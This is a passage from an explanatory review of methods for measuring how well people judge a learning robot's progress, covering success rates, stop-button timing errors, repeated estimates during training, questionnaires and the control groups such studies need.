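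For most users, the success rate is probably the best reference, if the researcher measures it on a frozen copy of the policy with exploration switched off. In an online study reported in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), 13 participants wanted the robot's real success rate or examples of failure on the task, and eight wanted to watch repeated attempts. But a success rate can't show whether a robot that has stopped improving has found the best solution or got stuck with a poor one, which a teacher also needs to know when deciding whether to continue.

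### What observers can tell without any speech

Hilpert and colleagues asked people directly what they thought a learning agent was doing, without letting them teach it. A teacher's feedback changes a robot's behaviour, which makes it hard to separate what the teacher understands from what the teacher has caused.

In the first study, nine people watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes, and thought aloud for about 45 minutes. Five were students who had encountered reinforcement learning before. The researchers identified four themes in the 264 statements from these interviews. In the second study, with 34 people, they divided each theme into four kinds.

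| Theme | Mentions in the interviews | Kinds found in the second study |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 23 | Achieving the task, doing it well, exploring the surroundings, having no goal |
| Knowledge | 36 | Of outcomes, of procedures, of the surroundings, none |
| Decision making | 50 | Undirected, based on experience, based on expected outcomes, none |
| Learning mechanisms | 18 | Exploring, feedback, reasoning, none |

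The second study used two tasks and two algorithms. A cleaning robot used a table of Q-values to learn to remove two patches of dirt and reach an exit without breaking vases. A robot arm learned to push a box of medication across a table, using neural networks that can produce continuous movements. The researchers saved copies of each policy during training, filmed them and cut each film into early, middle and late clips.

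After each clip, participants estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned, then answered an open question on each theme. The 34 participants each answered four questions on each of six clips, giving the 816 responses, which the researchers split into 1,105 statements. One investigator did most of the coding, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between coders, so the exact divisions between themes are less certain than the progress ratings.

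The ratings rose steadily in both tasks. Participants thought the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the arm was ahead later, which matched the crossover in the agents' reward curves. An assumption that practice helps could explain why later clips got higher ratings, but not the crossover. People evidently picked up real differences in progress from behaviour alone, without speech, facial expressions or other signals from the robot.

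This is a serious problem for claims that speech helps people judge progress, because their good estimates may not come from the speech. In the stop-button study of robot self-talk, every group's robot spoke, used facial expressions or did both, so no group judged progress from behaviour alone. Comments can help most when behaviour is misleading, for example when a robot succeeds by luck or explores in a way that looks aimless.

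The result may not hold for a passer-by, because participants had read a description of the task and its rewards. Also, it was participants' average ratings that matched the reward curves, and an average can be accurate even when individual ratings are not, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

People were less reliable about how the robots learned. One interviewee said the agent "thinks whether he can take the third" row. In the second study, one participant believed the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants, and another believed it was calculating the right path to the dirt. The robot did neither; except when exploring, it looked up the values of its possible moves in each state. Only eight statements about learning mechanisms mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning.

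The interviewers' questions about what was going on in the agent's "brain" may have encouraged such answers, as may the human-looking figure on the screen. Hilpert and colleagues replaced both the questions and the figure in the second study, but people still credited the robots with reasoning. The new questions still included what goals the robot had and how it made decisions, though some participants answered that it had no goals or made no decisions.

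A person can therefore judge a robot's progress correctly but misunderstand how it made that progress. A teacher who thinks the robot plans its route around quadrants may expect it to cope when the furniture moves, but the robot's table of values for the old layout would be of little use. Asking users only to estimate progress as a percentage would not reveal this misunderstanding.

### Showing teachers what the robot knows

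Some robots learn things that a program can list exactly, which gives researchers a clear reference. Hirschmanner, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Transparency Methods in a Robot Word-Learning System*, studied a Pepper robot that learned the names of objects and actions. A person moved objects on a table while describing what they were doing, as in "I take the box and put it next to the can." The robot scored each pairing of a word with an object or action by how much more often the two occurred together than chance would predict:

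score = log[P(both) ÷ (P(word) × P(object))] ÷ −log P(both)

Suppose that, in 20 descriptions, the teacher says "box" five times, moves the box five times, and does both together four times. The score is log(0.2 ÷ 0.0625) ÷ −log 0.2, or about 0.72. If the teacher says "the" in every description, that word scores 0 for the box because it occurs just as often with everything else.

The researchers compared a basic version of the robot with two that revealed more. One displayed its current vocabulary and speech recognition output on a tablet. The other looked and pointed at objects to ask about them or to announce a word it had learned. Hirschmanner and Vincze (2022), in *Robot Learning from Humans in Everyday Life Scenarios*, report that in a study with 32 people, performance did not differ significantly between the three versions. Pointing made people interact more with the robot but added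 noise to the data it learned from. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, neither addition significantly increased transparency.

Teachers who knew more about the system's state felt more in control and thought the robot had learned more successfully. The knowledge may not have caused these impressions, since a robot that is learning well may also be easier to follow. The study was small and could have missed a modest benefit, but it shows that researchers can't assume teachers will understand a robot's progress just because the robot displays what it knows.

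A stricter test is to create a gap in the robot's learning and check whether users notice it. In an experiment described in *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a robot asked people twelve questions about their preferences, but the researchers prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. Participants then rated how well it had learned each preference. When the robot had chosen its questions only to gain information, people were undecided about every preference, including those it had learned. When it had also chosen questions to reveal what it knew, people correctly recognized that it had not learned which cup to pick up.

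Asking people whether they could follow the robot's progress is much less reliable. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) describes a robot that used its gaze to show what it had learned about sorting objects into bins. People who understood the gaze were better at recognising that the robot had learned one of the rules. But even people who misunderstood the gaze felt that it helped them tell what the robot knew (p = 0.049) and when to stop teaching (p = 0.036).

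### Scoring the moment an observer stops

A stop button turns a judgment about progress into a number:

error = episode at which the observer stops − episode at which the agent converges

Suppose one observer stops a robot at episode 10 when it would have converged at episode 12, for an error of −2. Another observer stops a robot at episode 11 when it had converged at episode 9, for an error of +2. The average error is zero, which looks like perfect timing although both observers were wrong. The average absolute error, which ignores the signs, is 2.

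If two other observers each stop one episode late, their average error is +1, which looks worse than the first pair's. But their average absolute error is also 1, so they were closer. Researchers should report both figures. The signed average is still useful because stopping early puts a partly trained robot to work, while stopping late wastes time.

Training also has to continue after the observer presses the button. Otherwise, when someone presses it early, researchers can't tell when the robot would have converged. Researchers also need a rule for people who never press the button. Leaving them out would make the group look more accurate by removing those who would have stopped latest.

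The choice of reference can reverse the results. Suppose one person stops the corridor robot at episode 10 and another at episode 70. Measured from the episode at which "right" scores highest in every cell, their errors are +7 and +67, so the first person is more accurate. Measured from the episode at which the values converge, their errors are −69 and −9, so the second person is more accurate. A researcher who chose the reference after seeing the data could pick the winner, so researchers have to choose it beforehand and match it to the question that participants answer. If participants are told to "stop when it knows the best route", the reference should depend on the policy, not on whether the values have settled.

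### Scoring estimates made during training

A stop button records one judgment per person. Researchers can learn more by pausing training several times and asking, "If the robot tried 100 times now, how often would it succeed?" They can then run a frozen copy of the policy 100 times to measure its success rate. For a robot that really succeeds half the time, this measurement will typically be off by about five percentage points.

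Suppose the true success rates at four pauses are 10%, 30%, 60% and 80%.

| Observer | Estimates (%) | Average error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30, 50, 80, 100 | +20 | 20 |
| Ben | 45, 45, 45, 45 | 0 | 25 |
| Cleo | 20, 20, 70, 70 | 0 | 10 |

Ana's estimates correlate perfectly with the true values, but she would trust the robot too early. Ben's average error is zero, even though he has noticed no learning. Cleo is the most accurate, although she misses the improvement between the first two pauses. Researchers need the absolute error to distinguish her from Ben, and the individual estimates to see what each person got wrong.

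People lose nothing by giving an inaccurate percentage, so some may answer carelessly. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants instead bet on whether a robot would succeed before watching each video. Each losing bet on the robot reduced their payout by two dollars. At the end, they also estimated the odds of future success and rated their confidence. The study was about failures, but a researcher could use the same kind of bet at several stages of training. Unless the stakes or odds vary, a bet shows only whether someone's estimate of the chance of success is above or below a threshold.

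Studies also need to collect judgments over enough time. *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports how people rated robots over repeated sessions. One version learned only from new examples, which tends to make a system forget old ones. After the first session, its competence ratings were not distinguishable from those of two other versions. After the last, it averaged 3.27 out of 7, while the others averaged 4.49 and 4.63. A study with a single session would have missed this difference, and a study that includes only steadily improving robots can't show whether people notice forgetting.

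### Questionnaires and other indirect measures

Habibian and colleagues found that researchers mostly measure people's understanding of a learning robot indirectly, often through questionnaires after the session. Many of these concern situational awareness, a person's knowledge of what is happening and what will happen next. With some standard methods, researchers ask about details of the task and can check the answers. With others, they ask people how aware they felt, which has the same weakness as asking whether the robot's gaze was helpful.

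Researchers also measure trust and mental workload, usually with surveys. Workload matters because a detailed display may improve awareness but take so much effort to read that it leaves the teacher little attention for teaching. Other measures include how long people teach, how many corrections they give and how much effort each one takes. These are hard to interpret alone. A teacher may give few corrections because the robot has learned the task, or because they wrongly believe it has.

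Questionnaires given at the end of a task also can't show when someone's understanding changed. Researchers have tracked eye movements, heart rate and brain activity during the task, but Habibian and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how well such signals reflect a person's mental model. For example, someone may look at the robot's goal because they understand its plan or because the plan puzzles them.

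Their own case study combined several measures. Twelve people corrected a robot arm that was learning to assemble a chair. In one condition, they could only watch its behaviour. In the other two, they also saw its planned positions and were told where it was uncertain, either through a monitor or through an augmented-reality headset and a wristband that squeezed the wrist without vibrating. Each person tried all three conditions, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any of them.

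When people saw only the robot's behaviour, they misjudged which chair leg it was working on 35% of the time and corrected the wrong part of the task. With either display, they made no such mistakes, and the robot then learned to place the legs more accurately. This is good evidence that the displays improved teaching, but only indirect evidence about how well people judge progress, because someone can know which leg the robot is reaching for without knowing how well it has learned to insert it.

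### The controls a study needs

A study of spoken progress reports needs a control group that watches the same robot without speech, facial expressions or any other added signals. Everyone should also see the same recorded training runs. If each person watches a new run, some robots will learn faster than others, which makes it hard to separate differences between robots from differences between observers. Recordings rule out live teaching, so researchers would have to test separately whether better judgments lead to better teaching.

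Another group should hear comments that carry no information about the robot's progress. A program could play comments from a different run at the same rate, so that the voice and phrases stay the same. If these comments help as much as the real ones, the benefit must come from something other than their content, such as keeping people's attention on the screen.

The robots in such a study should include one that does not learn. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration*, showed 48 people a virtual robot watching a coach demonstrate sports such as boxing and rowing. The robot stood still, followed the coach's movements with its gaze, roughly copied them, or combined gaze and copying. Participants thought the robots that showed engagement were better learners and expected more from them, although none of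 the robots had a learning algorithm. They also rated the demonstrations as more suitable when the robot copied them, although the quality of the demonstrations was the same.

In a pilot with 30 people, changing the delay before a robot copied a movement affected whether people thought it was learning. About 70% agreed that it was learning with a one-second delay, and ratings were significantly lower at half a second and at two seconds. Comments such as "I am getting better" could easily have a similar effect. Including a robot that makes such comments without improving would show whether people still notice the lack of progress.

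Finally, the groups have to be large enough. If speech reduced the absolute error by half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect, a study comparing two groups would need about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With fewer people, finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that speech doesn't help.
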